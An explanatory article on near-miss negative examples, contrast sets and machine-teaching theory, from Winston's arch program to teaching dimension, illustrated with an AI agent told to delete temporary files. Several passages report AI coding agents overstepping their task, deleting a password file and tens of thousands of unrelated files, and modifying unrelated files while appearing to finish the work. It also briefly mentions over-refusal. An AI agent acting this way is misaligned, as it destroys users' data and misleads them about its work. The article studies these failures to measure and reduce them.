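# Near-miss negative examples for teaching AI systems task boundaries

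## What is a near miss, and how is the precision of a boundary measured?

In machine learning, a near miss is a negative example that differs from a positive one in few respects, ideally only one. The term comes from a learning program Patrick Winston wrote at MIT in 1970. The intuition comes from ordinary teaching, where a child learning the word "dog" probably learns more from seeing a wolf than a chair. Researchers have since tried versions of the idea on text classifiers, image models and chatbots, under several names and with mixed results.

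Near misses matter more now that developers give AI systems tasks with limits. A chatbot should refuse some requests and answer others that use nearly the same words. A coding agent, a language model that runs commands on a user's computer, should change only the files that the job requires. Users rarely state such limits in full, so the system has to infer them, largely from examples. We can measure whether near misses help it do so if we can define a precise boundary.

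### An agent that deletes temporary files

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the temporary files on a laptop. A concept is the set of cases that count as instances of something, and the concept here is "files this agent should delete". An old browser cache file is a positive example, a member of the concept. A family photograph is a distant negative example, because it differs from the cache file in location, format, origin and how the user would feel about losing it. A file in the temporary folder that a running program still needs is a near miss. It looks just like the cache file and differs in only one respect, but that difference makes it a negative example, because deleting it may crash the program or destroy work.

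The true boundary is the division the user intends between files to delete and files to keep, and the learned boundary is the division the agent applies.

If a learner is trained on a thousand old cache files labelled "delete" and a thousand photographs labelled "keep", many rules fit the data perfectly, including "delete anything in the temporary folder" and "delete anything that is not an image". The intended rule, "delete temporary files that nothing needs any more", also fits, but the data doesn't favour it over the others, and a learner that prefers simple rules can easily adopt the temporary-folder rule. Location is then a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Another thousand photographs would not rule out either wrong rule. A single near miss, such as a cache file in the temporary folder that is still in use and labelled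 "keep", contradicts both, which is why people hope that near misses will raise sample efficiency, the amount a learner improves per training example.

The learner can still infer the wrong rule from this file, though. If the in-use file is also newer than the caches, the rule "delete temporary files older than a week" fits every example the learner has seen. The definition includes "ideally in only one" because each extra difference between a near miss and its positive neighbour gives the learner another wrong way to explain the label.

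Real agents meet similar cases. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent products a casual request to tidy a directory of five files. Two were trash and two belonged to the project. The fifth, .env.old, looked like a stale leftover but held the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted it. In September 2026, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, an agent rebuilding a test environment followed Windows junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders, into a developer's working files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the agent deleted about 55,550 files, of which it was meant to delete about 7,300 (13%).

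### Neighbouring terms

Several other terms turn up alongside "near miss", sometimes as synonyms for it, and the differences matter when one reads the experiments.

A near miss is an example that lies close to the true boundary, which depends on the task and not on the model being trained. A hard negative is a negative example that the current model finds difficult to tell from a positive one, so the hard negatives change when the model changes. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a typical way to find them, which is to select, for each image and its matching caption, the wrong caption or wrong image to which the model assigns the highest similarity score. A holiday photograph named tmp_4471.jpg might be a hard negative for an agent that relies on file names, although a person would classify it easily. The in-use file stops being a hard negative once the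 agent has learned to check for running programs, but it remains a near miss.

Engineers look for hard negatives because a model may learn very little from easy ones. In one kind of image training, *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) found that the hardest 5% of negatives were necessary and sufficient, and that the other 95% were neither. Some of the hardest negatives belonged to the same class as the image they were supposed to contrast with. Such an example is called a false negative, because it is a member of the concept but the training data labels it a non-member.

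The term "counterfactual pair" describes how examples are made. An annotator edits a seed example as little as possible to change its correct label, and keeps both versions. Changing "no program is using this file" to "the video editor is using this file" produces such a pair, and its negative example is a near miss. Near misses also occur unedited in the logs of any busy computer, and a careless edit can change the label but alter too much else to produce a near miss.

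A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). These labels only rank the answers, so both can be wrong. If one agent deletes a single in-use file and another deletes fifty, the first run is marked as better, although both runs failed. The two answers may be almost identical or have nothing in common.

All of these can show a learner where a concept stops, but none of them, used alone, shows which unlikely-looking cases the concept must still include. A training set therefore also needs hard positives, which are members of the concept that look like non-members. For example, a photo viewer's leftover thumbnail sits in the Pictures folder and looks like a family photograph, but the viewer can regenerate it at any time. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) illustrates what happens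 without hard positives in models that match images with captions. Fine-tuning on hard negatives alone taught a model that any edit to a caption makes it wrong, while fine-tuning on hard positives alone taught that edits never matter.

### Why a good average can hide a bad boundary

Suppose the laptop holds 1,000 files: 590 stale caches, 400 photographs and documents, and 10 temporary files in use. An agent that deletes everything in the temporary folder handles 990 files correctly and scores 99%, but it gets every near miss wrong because it deletes all 10 files in use. An agent that keeps those 10 files but fails to delete 10 stale caches also scores 99%, and most users would much prefer it.

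Task-completion scores don't reveal the problem either. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks while still appearing to complete them.

Near misses are rare in most data, and a test set normally comes from the same source as the training set, so both lack the same kinds of examples. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call these absences systematic gaps. One of their examples is a well-known collection of sentence pairs in which the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the first sentence implies the second. A model can use this pattern to score well without understanding either sentence. Out-of-distribution data, meaning test data from a different source or in a different style, may expose the model's reliance on such patterns,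 but it changes many things at once, so it gives little information about where the boundary is wrong.

Their remedy is the contrast set, a small group of test items that experts make by slightly editing one item, with correct labels on both sides of the boundary. For a test item *x* and a distance measure *d*, the local decision boundary around *x* is the set of all nearby items together with their correct labels, {(*x′*, *y′*) : *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*}. A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually one in which most labels differ from that of *x*. In practice, experts use their judgement in place of *d*. A model is contrast-consistent on a contrast set only if it labels every item correctly, and its contrast consistency over a whole test is the share of contrast sets it labels entirely correctly.

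A contrast set for the file agent could start from a video editor's scratch file:

| Test item | Correct action | Agent that deletes anything in the temporary folder | Agent that deletes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch file in the temporary folder, editor closed | delete | right | wrong |
| Same file, editor open and using it | keep | wrong | right |
| Same file, editor closed, but the file holds the only copy of an unsaved project | keep | wrong | right |
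| Same file, editor closed, but the file is in the Documents folder | delete | wrong | wrong |

Neither agent passes, and the pattern of errors shows what each is doing.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing language datasets and ran a leading or nearly leading model of the time on each. The scores, in percent, fell everywhere. These are five of the ten, and the measures differ somewhat from task to task:

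| Task | Original test items | Edited items | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions that need arithmetic or sorting (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Which word a prepositional phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

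To check whether the edited items were simply harder or sloppier, the researchers took the test themselves on four of the datasets, and none of them answered items they had created. Their scores barely changed on three (from 94.3 to 93.9 on the film reviews, for instance) and fell by 6.8 points on the fourth, where the model's score had fallen by 15.1.

Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones still do worse on whole sets than on single items. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,272 pairs of images that differ only in a culturally loaded detail. In one pair, a plate given as a gift in Japan has four fish on it in one image and three in the other. The Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death. Models must classify each image as following local norms, violating them or having no bearing on them. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, got both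 images right in 25.3% of pairs. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 55.8 on single images.

Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal that a model's boundary is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every item near the boundary. They also advised against using a model to help build the sets, because that could tailor the test to the model's quirks. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found a related problem when it compared human checking of paired sentences with checking by a language model. On a French benchmark, every model tested scored higher on the version that the language model had filtered, by 3.4 points on average, because the filter had removed pairs that models find hard. On an English benchmark, where the filter removed only 31 pairs, the average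 did not change.

The wording of a test can also reveal the boundary. When a test by Qu and colleagues included a paragraph that spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch, it mostly measured whether the agent could read that paragraph. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs in which Claude Code (running a model called GLM-4.6) overstepped from 0.0% to 17.1% on the same 76 scenarios.

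### Reading the scores

Consistency scores can look alarmingly low partly because a model must get every item in a set right. If a model is right on 90% of items and its errors are independent, it gets all of a four-item set right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). To get 90% of such sets fully right, it would need to be right on about 97.4% of items. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between sets of similar size.

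Errors on the items in a set may not be independent. With 90% accuracy on each of the four items, full-set accuracy can be anywhere from 60%, if no two errors fall in the same set, to 90%, if they always fall together. Multiplying the item scores gives the full-set accuracy expected if errors were independent. For the film reviews, this is 79%, close to the 77.8% that Gardner and colleagues measured. For the prepositional phrases, it is about 30%, but the measured figure was 17.3%. The parser's errors tended to fall in different sets because it tended to attach the phrase to the same word whatever the phrase said, which made it right on one version and wrong on the other.

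The extreme case is a model that always gives the same answer. It can get every item on one side of the boundary right, so a test needs items on both sides. An agent that deletes nothing makes no errors on near misses. A chatbot that refuses everything never helps a criminal, but it also refuses requests it should answer, which is called over-refusal. *Lost with a Map* (2026) reports a result close to this extreme. On paired questions about which of two values was still current, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 43.4% of items correctly but got both items right in only 2.7% of pairs.

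Separate scores are still useful when pair scores are reported. *IBBench-Light* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on records that each contained a reference code and an instruction. The user asked the model either to carry out the instruction or to return only the code. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 132 of 144 requests to carry out the instruction and 109 of 144 requests for only the code, an average of 83.7%, but it succeeded on both requests in only 97 of the 144 pairs, or 67.4%. It never failed both requests for the same record, so 97 is the lowest pair total possible given the two separate scores. A developer who saw only the pair score would not know that the model was worse at leaving instructions alone than at following them, and the two failures need different fixes.

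The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. A stale cache that survives wastes some disk space, while a deleted project file may be gone for good, so an agent's owner needs to know both rates and decide how to balance them. Qu and colleagues report them separately. With the model Sonnet 4.6, the rate of overstepping was 27.7% inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, a rival product that stops to ask before continuing. Across the models they ran in both products, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%. The OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out, which may make them look slightly better, but OpenHands does not seem to have avoided overstepping by leaving tasks unfinished.

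## How did the first near-miss learning programs work?

Winston's program learned about structures made of children's building blocks. He described the method in his doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), and published it in 1975. A human teacher showed the program one scene at a time and said whether it was an arch, which is two upright posts with a third block, the lintel, lying across them. After each scene the program revised its description of an arch, and this description was its learned boundary.

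The program turned each scene into a network and compared the networks instead of the pictures. Points in the network stood for blocks and their properties, and labelled arrows stood for relations such as "supports" and "touches". Minsky and Papert (1971) explain in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* that the network recorded only relative positions, so two arches that look quite different could have the same network. A near miss was therefore a scene whose network differed little from the description. For example, knocking the lintel off an arch changes only one kind of arrow, even though it changes much of the picture.

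### Teaching the program what an arch is

Winston was still teaching the example forty years later, in *Learning* (2010), a recorded MIT lecture. The teacher starts with an ordinary arch, and the program stores the arch's network as the first description. The program can't yet distinguish the facts that matter from those that don't, so it treats the lintel's white color and its support by the posts the same way.

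In the second scene the lintel no longer rests on the posts, and the teacher says this is not an arch. The program compares the new network with its description and finds that both "supports" arrows are missing. It counts this as one difference that occurs twice. Nothing else has changed, so the missing support must be why the scene is not an arch, and the program changes "supports" to "must support" in its description.

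Next, the teacher puts the lintel back but pushes the posts together, which again is not an arch. This time the new network has extra arrows because the posts touch, so the program adds "must not touch" to its description.

The fourth scene is a proper arch with a red lintel. The program now records that the lintel can be white or red. If the next arch has a blue lintel, and the program's world has only those three colours, the program changes the description to allow any colour. It keeps the colour arrow but points it at a marker for "anything", so the description still shows that the program has learned something about colour.

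Finally, the teacher presents an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. The program has a hierarchy of shapes and looks for the smallest class that contains both. In the version that Minsky and Papert describe, that class is "prism", so the program now accepts any prism as a lintel, including kinds it was never shown. If the new lintel had been a pyramid, the smallest class would have been "object", and the program would have accepted any object.

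The program narrows its description after each near miss and widens it after each positive example. A program given only arches would never learn that support is required.

Minsky and Papert present the two near misses in the opposite order, and the program learns the same two rules. They mention that the program at first took the scene with touching posts for an arch, because that was the closest match in its memory. The scene was therefore a hard negative as well as a near miss. The program ends up defining an arch as a prism supported by two upright blocks that do not touch. They concede that this isn't quite what an adult means by the word, since it leaves out the passage through the middle, so an arch with its opening bricked up might still qualify.

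Both accounts contrast learning from five or six scenes with learning by small numerical adjustments over many examples. Today's language models learn in roughly the second way, though Minsky and Papert wrongly suspected that no such method could work for networks with several layers. But these models have no built-in step that finds the difference between two descriptions and marks it as a rule. That step allowed Winston's program to learn so much from a single near miss.

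### Why the number of differences matters

If the lintel in the second scene had been red as well as off its posts, the example would have been ambiguous, like the in-use file that was also newer than the caches. It could have meant that an arch's lintel must be supported, that it must not be red, or both. If the program adopted both rules, it would wrongly reject arches with red lintels. With *k* differences, any non-empty combination of them could be the reason, which gives 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 possible explanations. One difference gives one explanation, two give three, and five give 31.

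Winston's program could choose the most promising explanation and backtrack if a later scene contradicted it. But according to Porter's *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning* (1983), Winston's main remedy was to allow only near misses as negative examples. Positive examples needed no such restriction, because if an arch differs from the description in five ways, all five differences are harmless, and the program can relax all five requirements at once.

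A near miss that differs from earlier examples in only one way can still be ambiguous. An instructor in a recitation class on MIT OpenCourseWare imagines a program that has seen only blue lamps and then meets a near miss that is identical but red. The program could conclude that a lamp must be blue, or only that it must not be red, which would allow a green lamp. The near miss shows that colour matters, but the program needs another example to learn which colours are allowed.

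Near misses also made the comparison easier. Before the program could list differences, it had to decide which block in the new scene corresponded to which block in the description. The number of possible pairings grows from six with three blocks to 362,880 with nine. Porter points out that Winston avoided competing matches by expecting the teacher to show scenes that differed little from the description. If a scene barely resembled an arch, the program could easily compare the wrong blocks and learn a rule from a difference that did not exist.

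### What the teacher had to know

This arrangement gave the teacher a lot of work. A single difference meant one difference in the program's network, so the teacher had to know how the program represented scenes. A change might alter several arrows or none, however trivial or important it looked to a person.

The order of the lessons also mattered, because Winston's program measured nearness from its current description of an arch, which changed after every lesson. For example, the program might be shown a scene with a wedge as the lintel and posts that touch. If it had already seen a proper arch with a wedge on top, the touching posts would be the only difference, and it would learn the right rule. If it had seen only bricks on top, the wedge would be a second difference and the lesson would be ambiguous, even though the scene is the same distance from the true boundary in both cases.

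The teacher also had to label every example correctly. If the teacher labeled just one arch with a red lintel "not an arch", the program would learn that an arch can't have a red lintel, or that it must have a white one.

In *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015) identify three further limitations that no teacher could have fixed. The procedure for matching scenes worked only for blocks, and Winston tested the program on nothing else. The program also kept only one description per concept, so it could not learn a concept whose members come in two different forms.

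In the lecture, Winston treats the teacher's role as a normal part of teaching rather than a defect. He holds that any teacher must know what the student already understands and how the student learns. The mistakes worth explaining are those at the edge of what the student knows. A mistake about something learned long ago needs only a reminder, and one about something far too advanced can wait. This position is reasonable for a program meant to model human learning, but much less attractive if the aim is to save human effort.

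One alternative was to drop the lessons and supply all the examples at once. Ryszard Michalski's INDUCE program picked one positive example, loosened its description in many ways, and kept the versions that covered the most positives and the fewest negatives. If one rule could not cover every positive example, the program started again from another and joined the rules with "or". Nobody had to arrange the examples or make sure the negatives were near misses. Winston says Michalski's method produced better descriptions of soybean diseases than the plant pathology books. He thought this approach suited computers, which have plenty of memory, and that learning from one example at a time suited people, who don't.

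### Keeping every description that fits

In *Version Spaces* (1977), Tom Mitchell proposed a different way for a program to avoid guessing. The program keeps track of every rule consistent with the examples so far and deletes those that a new example contradicts. The remaining rules are the version space. Mitchell discussed version spaces in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy.

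A version space can be huge, so the program stores only the most specific and most general descriptions that fit the examples. Everything in between also fits. Porter describes how this worked in LEX, a later program by Mitchell and colleagues that learned when to use particular methods for solving integrals. A positive example makes the program broaden the most specific descriptions just enough to cover the new case, while a negative example makes it narrow the most general ones just enough to exclude the case. Learning ends when the two sets meet at a single description.

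A simplified arch shows how near misses affect a version space. In this example, only three facts could matter: the posts support the lintel, the posts stand apart, and the lintel is white. Each fact is either required or irrelevant, so eight descriptions fit the first arch.

| Next scene | Arch? | Descriptions that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lintel off the posts | no | 4 |
| Posts touching | no | 2 |
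| Red lintel | yes | 1 |

Now replace the two near misses with one scene in which the lintel is off the posts, the posts touch and the lintel is red. This rules out only the description with no requirements at all, and seven remain. The red arch then reduces the seven to three, because the program still can't tell whether an arch needs support, a gap or both. Showing the same distant negative again would achieve nothing. (The next section asks how many examples such choices can save in general.)

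A distant negative example can mislead Winston's program, but this learner only learns less from it than from a near miss. The teacher can also present the scenes in any order, because the same descriptions remain at the end.

In Edinburgh, Gordon Plotkin, Richard Young and a colleague named Linz applied a similar idea directly to Winston's program and reported their reconstruction in 1977. *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (Bundy, 1981) documents a version for other people to use. The program keeps an upper and a lower description of the concept, each made up of positions in small trees of related terms. In one tree, two objects are either separate or touching, and touching objects either "marry" or "abut".

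If the lintel marries its post in the first arch, the lower description is "marries" and the upper one is "any relation". In the next scene, the lintel abuts the post. This relation falls between the two descriptions, in what Bundy calls the grey area, so the program asks the teacher whether the scene is an arch. If it is, the program raises the lower description to "touch", the smallest category that covers both relations. If it isn't, the program lowers the upper description to "marries", and the two descriptions become the same.

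The grey area marked what the program had yet to learn, so the program could report when a scene added nothing new. It could also report when it had finished learning, whereas Winston's program continued until the teacher was satisfied. The program with the grey area still relied on near misses, though. It matched the blocks in a scene to those in the description by trying every pairing and choosing the one that made the scene look most like a member of the concept. This assumed that even the negatives were almost members.

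Neither method copes well with mistakes. If the teacher contradicts an earlier answer, the Edinburgh program tries to revise one of its choices and then, in Bundy's words, will "collapse in a heap". In a version space, once a wrong label has eliminated the correct description, no later example brings it back, and eventually there may be no descriptions left. The textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* notes that this happens easily. Hirsh (1994), in *Generalizing Version Spaces*, extended the method to ambiguous and inconsistent data by building a separate version space for each piece of information and keeping the descriptions they have in common.

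### Programs that find their own near misses

Minsky and Papert thought a child could learn about arches without a teacher. In their example, a child with a toy car wants to build an obstacle that takes two hands to get the car through. A proper arch does this. If the posts touch, the car can't get through, and if they don't support a lintel, getting it through is too easy. The game provides the labels, although the child still has to come across the near misses while playing.

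In *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses*, McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2010) of Northwestern University describe a program that learns from drawings and looks for near misses in its own memory. People drew objects in a program called CogSketch and labelled the parts, and CogSketch worked out relations such as which parts touched. For each new sketch, the learner searched for the most similar one with the opposite label. If the two were similar enough, it treated them as a near-miss pair, lined up their parts and listed the differences. Anything true only of the positive sketch became a provisional requirement, and anything true only of the negative became a provisional prohibition.

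Pairs found this way can easily have more than one difference. In one case the program compared an arch that had a wedge on top with a non-arch that had a block on top and touching posts. It treated every difference as important, so it wrongly required an arch to have a wedge on top. The program corrected the error when it merged this arch with a similar one that had a block on top, because merging deletes any requirement that some member of the group fails to meet. The Northwestern program could therefore start from imperfect near misses and use positive examples to remove the bad rules, whereas Winston had prevented such rules by asking for better near misses.

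The test used 44 sketches, 16 of them decoys such as false arches. The rest showed arches, bridges, triangles, squares, and the bones of arms and legs. The program trained on 33 sketches and classified the other 11, and the researchers rotated the sets until it had classified all 44. It got 79% right with similarity alone and 86% with near-miss analysis, a net gain of three sketches. False positives fell from eight to two, but the number of real members it rejected rose from one to four because the near misses had made some of its rules too strict. Hard negatives without hard positives had a similar effect in the caption-matching models described earlier.

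Both conditions used the same sketches, and the researchers only switched the near-miss analysis on or off. The result therefore measures the benefit of comparing similar examples already in the data. It doesn't show whether a teacher who can add ten more negatives should choose near misses or ordinary ones.

In the 2015 paper, McLure and colleagues tested a successor called ALIGN against two simpler versions. One classified each new case by its similarity to stored examples, and the other by its similarity to generalised descriptions of groups of examples. On a nearly identical set of 44 sketches, both simpler versions scored 55%, compared with 21% for chance. They report a 7% improvement with near misses. If that means percentage points, it is again about three sketches.

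The second task gave more convincing results. The researchers circled 60 places on maps from the strategy game Freeciv, ten each of isthmuses, peninsulas, straits, bays, archipelagos and islands. These concepts supply near misses for one another, since an isthmus is a strip of land between two bodies of water and a strait is a strip of water between two bodies of land. ALIGN scored 77%, compared with 62% for generalised descriptions and 53% for stored examples, so it led the next-best method by about nine places out of 60. The scores for ALIGN and generalised descriptions are probably slightly too high, because each is the method's best result over a range of similarity settings. The gain may be larger than in the first task partly because each map concept had ten examples, while most of the sketched concepts had four, so ALIGN had more positive examples with which to discard bad rules.

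McLure and colleagues also say that ALIGN needs orders of magnitude fewer examples than the neural networks of the time. But CogSketch gave ALIGN an average of 31 ready-made facts about each sketch and 60 about each place on the map, while an image network has to learn to extract such facts from pixels. Some of the reduction must therefore come from those facts rather than from the near misses.

The similarity setting had a large effect on the map task, where ALIGN did best with an intermediate value. When the setting allowed loosely similar pairs to count as near misses, ALIGN produced many rules based on accidental differences. When it required very close similarity, ALIGN formed smaller groups of positive examples, which left less evidence for removing the bad rules.

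## How many examples can a well-chosen contrast save in theory?

Suppose an agent should delete temporary files above a certain age, and a learner has to work out the cut-off from examples. If ages are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the cut-off is a point in that range. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar threshold to compare three sources of examples.

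If examples arrive at random, *n* of them lie about 1/*n* apart, and the cut-off could be anywhere in the gap between the oldest "keep" and the youngest "delete", so locating it to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples. A learner that can choose which ages to ask about needs about 10, because each question about the middle of the gap halves it. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, one on each side and no more than 0.001 apart. For a precision of one in a million, the three numbers become about a million, about 20 and two.

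When a teacher pairs a positive example with its near miss, much of the saving comes from the teacher already knowing the cut-off, rather than from the nearness of the two examples. A teacher who could state the cut-off would not need examples. Zhu and colleagues reply that people often can't put what they know into words. A geologist may have the boundary between two kinds of rock clearly in mind and still have to teach it with samples. Someone who wants to extract information from web pages may recognise the right passages without being able to write the rule.

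### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, worked out how much a helpful teacher can save in general. They start from a concept class *C*, which is the set of all rules the learner considers possible. A teaching set for a rule is a set of correctly labelled examples that fits this rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule needs the most examples:

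TD(*C*) = max<sub>*c* ∈ *C*</sub> min<sub>*T* ∈ 𝒯(*c*)</sub> |*T*|

Here 𝒯(*c*) is the set of all teaching sets of rule *c*. The definition assumes only that the learner never adopts a rule that contradicts an example.

For rules of the form "all of these features must be present", the best teaching set closely resembles Winston's lesson. The teacher shows one positive example that has only the required features, then repeats it once for each required feature, with only that feature removed. With *r* required features this takes *r* + 1 examples, or *r* if every feature is required, because the teacher can then leave out the positive example. For the simplified arch from the previous section, the teacher would show an arch with a red lintel, the same arch with the lintel off its posts, and the same arch with the posts touching. This is one scene fewer than before, because starting with a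 red lintel shows that the lintel need not be white.

Every teaching set needs at least one near miss for each requirement. For example, a looser rule might omit support and require only that the posts stand apart. To rule it out, the teacher needs a scene that the looser rule accepts and the true rule rejects, so the lintel must be unsupported and every other requirement must hold. No number of other negatives can replace that scene, and the same reasoning applies to each requirement.

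Other classes require more examples. To teach a box in *d* dimensions, such as "files between these two sizes and these two ages", the teacher needs two opposite corners and one point just outside each face. That makes 2 + 2*d* examples, or 22 in ten dimensions.

Some very simple classes can require the teacher to label every example. Suppose a user allows an agent to delete anything in a folder of 1,000 files, but the learner must rule out the possibility that one file is an exception. The teacher must label all 1,000 files "delete", since each label rules out only one possible exception. Near misses can't help because the folder contains no negatives. If the learner could instead assume that there was exactly one exception, the teacher would only need to label that file.

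Goldman and Kearns also showed that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But a teacher who always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining rules stays within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

### Learners that fit a model by optimisation

On a continuous line, the classic teaching dimension of a threshold is infinite, because any finite set of examples leaves a gap containing infinitely many cut-offs that fit. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, object that most modern learners pick one rule instead of keeping every rule that fits. These learners choose it by minimising a score that combines training error with a penalty on large weights. Liu and Zhu therefore define the teaching dimension for a particular learning algorithm as the size of the smallest training set from which that algorithm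 produces the target.

With this definition, two examples can teach an exact threshold to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary midway between the closest examples of opposite labels. Two examples also teach a flat boundary in any number of dimensions to an SVM and to logistic regression, which outputs a probability for each label.

These two examples don't have to be close together. If the true cut-off is 0.3, an SVM trained on ages 0.1 and 0.5 finds it exactly, while one trained on 0.29 and 0.35 puts it at 0.32. A close pair limits how large the error can be, but the SVM gets the cut-off exactly right only if the true value lies halfway between the two examples. An annotator who makes small edits controls the distance between the examples but usually doesn't know where their midpoint falls.

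The best teaching set can contain a wrong label. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that fits a line *y* = *θx*. Ordinary least squares recovers the slope from one accurate point, but ridge regression adds a penalty that shrinks the slope towards zero, so it learns the wrong value from the same point. With a true slope of 2, a penalty weight of 0.5 and a point at *x* = 1, the accurate label *y* = 2 produces a slope of 1.33. The teacher has to give *y* = 3 to produce a slope of 2.

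Curved boundaries take more examples to teach than flat ones. In *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks. Teaching it an exact flat boundary takes a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, *d*. If the boundary can be a polynomial of degree *k*, the number is of the order of C(*d* + *k* − 1, *k*), provided the target meets a mild condition. For ten inputs and degree three, that expression equals 220. With a Gaussian kernel, which allows very flexible boundaries, no finite set of examples teaches the exact boundary, so the teacher can only approximate it.

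### Asking for the nearest contrast

So far the teacher has chosen every example. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses a case and asks for its label. The reply contains the label and a contrast, the nearest case with the opposite label. If several such cases are equally near, the learner can't count on getting the most useful one. But because the contrast is the nearest, the learner can discard any rule that would give a nearer case the opposite label.

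In a weaker version, the learner names a distance and receives any case within that distance that has the opposite label. The table gives the number of queries each learner needs in the worst case. The first two rows allow an error of *ε*, except in the last column, where the learner identifies the rule exactly.

| Rule to learn | Labels only | Label and some opposite case within a chosen distance | Label and nearest opposite case |
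|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on a line | order of log(1/*ε*) | order of log(1/*ε*) | 1 |
| Box in *k* dimensions | order of *k* log(1/*ε*) | at least order of log(1/*ε*), at most order of log(*k*/*ε*) | 2 |
| All of certain features present, out of *m* | *m* | order of log *m* | 1 |
| An odd number of certain features present, out of *m* | *m* | *m* − 1 or *m* | *m* − 1 or *m* |

For the cut-off, the nearest contrast to any query is the cut-off itself. For the box, the learner asks about the point where every measurement is zero. If that point is outside the box, the nearest point inside is the box's lowest corner, where distance is the sum of the differences along each axis. A query about the opposite corner of the space gives the box's highest corner in the same way. Two queries are enough even in a thousand dimensions, although each returns two labelled cases.

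A contrast that is near, but not guaranteed to be the nearest, saves much less. It saves almost nothing for the cut-off, because the learner still has to search for the right distance by repeated halving. Annotators supply this weaker contrast when they edit a sentence until its label changes without checking whether a smaller edit would work.

### A worked example with five features

Suppose the file agent records five yes-or-no facts about each file:

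1. it is in the temporary folder
2. it is more than a week old
3. no program needs it
4. it is larger than a megabyte
5. a browser created it

The user wants a file deleted exactly when facts 1 and 3 hold. The learner assumes each fact is either required or irrelevant, which allows 32 rules.

The learner queries 00000, a file for which all five facts are false. The label is "keep", and the nearest file labelled "delete" is 10100. The rule must reject 00000, so it requires at least one fact. It must accept 10100, so it can't require facts 2, 4 or 5. The rules "fact 1", "fact 3" and "facts 1 and 3" all still fit. The same ambiguity arose in Winston's program when a near miss differed in two ways.

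The learner can resolve this because the contrast is the nearest file to delete. If the rule were "fact 1", the nearest would have been 10000, which is one change away from 00000. If it were "fact 3", the nearest would have been 00100. Only "facts 1 and 3" makes 10100 the nearest, so the learner has found the rule with one query.

With labels alone, the learner would need five queries. It could ask about 01111, 10111 and so on, each testing whether one fact can be missing. A teacher following Goldman and Kearns would need three examples: 10100 labelled "delete", and 00100 and 10000 labelled "keep".

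This three-example set also shows why knowing the selection rule is so useful. If 10100 is the nearest file to 00000 with the opposite label, then every closer file must share 00000's label. Those are the five files for which exactly one fact is true, and they include the teacher's two near misses, 10000 and 00100. The learner can therefore infer the labels of both near misses without seeing them. Mansouri and colleagues suggest having the learner add such inferred labels to its own training data. That would let an ordinary learner benefit too, but only if the contrast is the nearest one. A single mistake about this would add wrong labels right beside the boundary.

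A learner that knows how its examples were selected may not need near misses at all. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) describes a teacher who shows two positive examples, 0100 and 0111, to a learner that considers rules requiring some features to be present and others absent. Four rules fit, including "accept everything". But a helpful teacher would have varied the first two features if they didn't matter, so the learner concludes that the first must be absent and the second present. Two examples are enough for any such rule, however many features there are, whereas a learner that ignores the teacher's intentions needs about one negative for each feature the rule constrains.

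A teacher and learner could cheat by numbering all the rules and all the examples in advance. The teacher could then transmit rule 57 by showing example 57, whatever its label. Zilles and colleagues designed their methods to exclude such coding tricks. Mansouri and colleagues prove that, if contrasts can be chosen in any way, one query can be enough for any countable class of rules over a countably infinite set of cases. The small numbers in the table are interesting only because "nearest" is a natural way to choose a contrast and was not designed to encode the answer.

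### Where the savings disappear

The last row of the table concerns parity rules, which accept a case if an odd number of certain features are present. Changing any one of those features changes the label, so every case has a near miss that differs from it in only one feature. But the contrast given in reply can change the same feature every time. The learner then finds out once that this feature matters and learns nothing from later contrasts. It still needs at least *m* − 1 queries, compared with *m* for labels alone.

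Decision lists are worse, and they look much more like real instructions. A decision list is a series of conditions checked in order, where the first condition that holds determines the label. For example:

- if the user has marked the file for deletion, delete it
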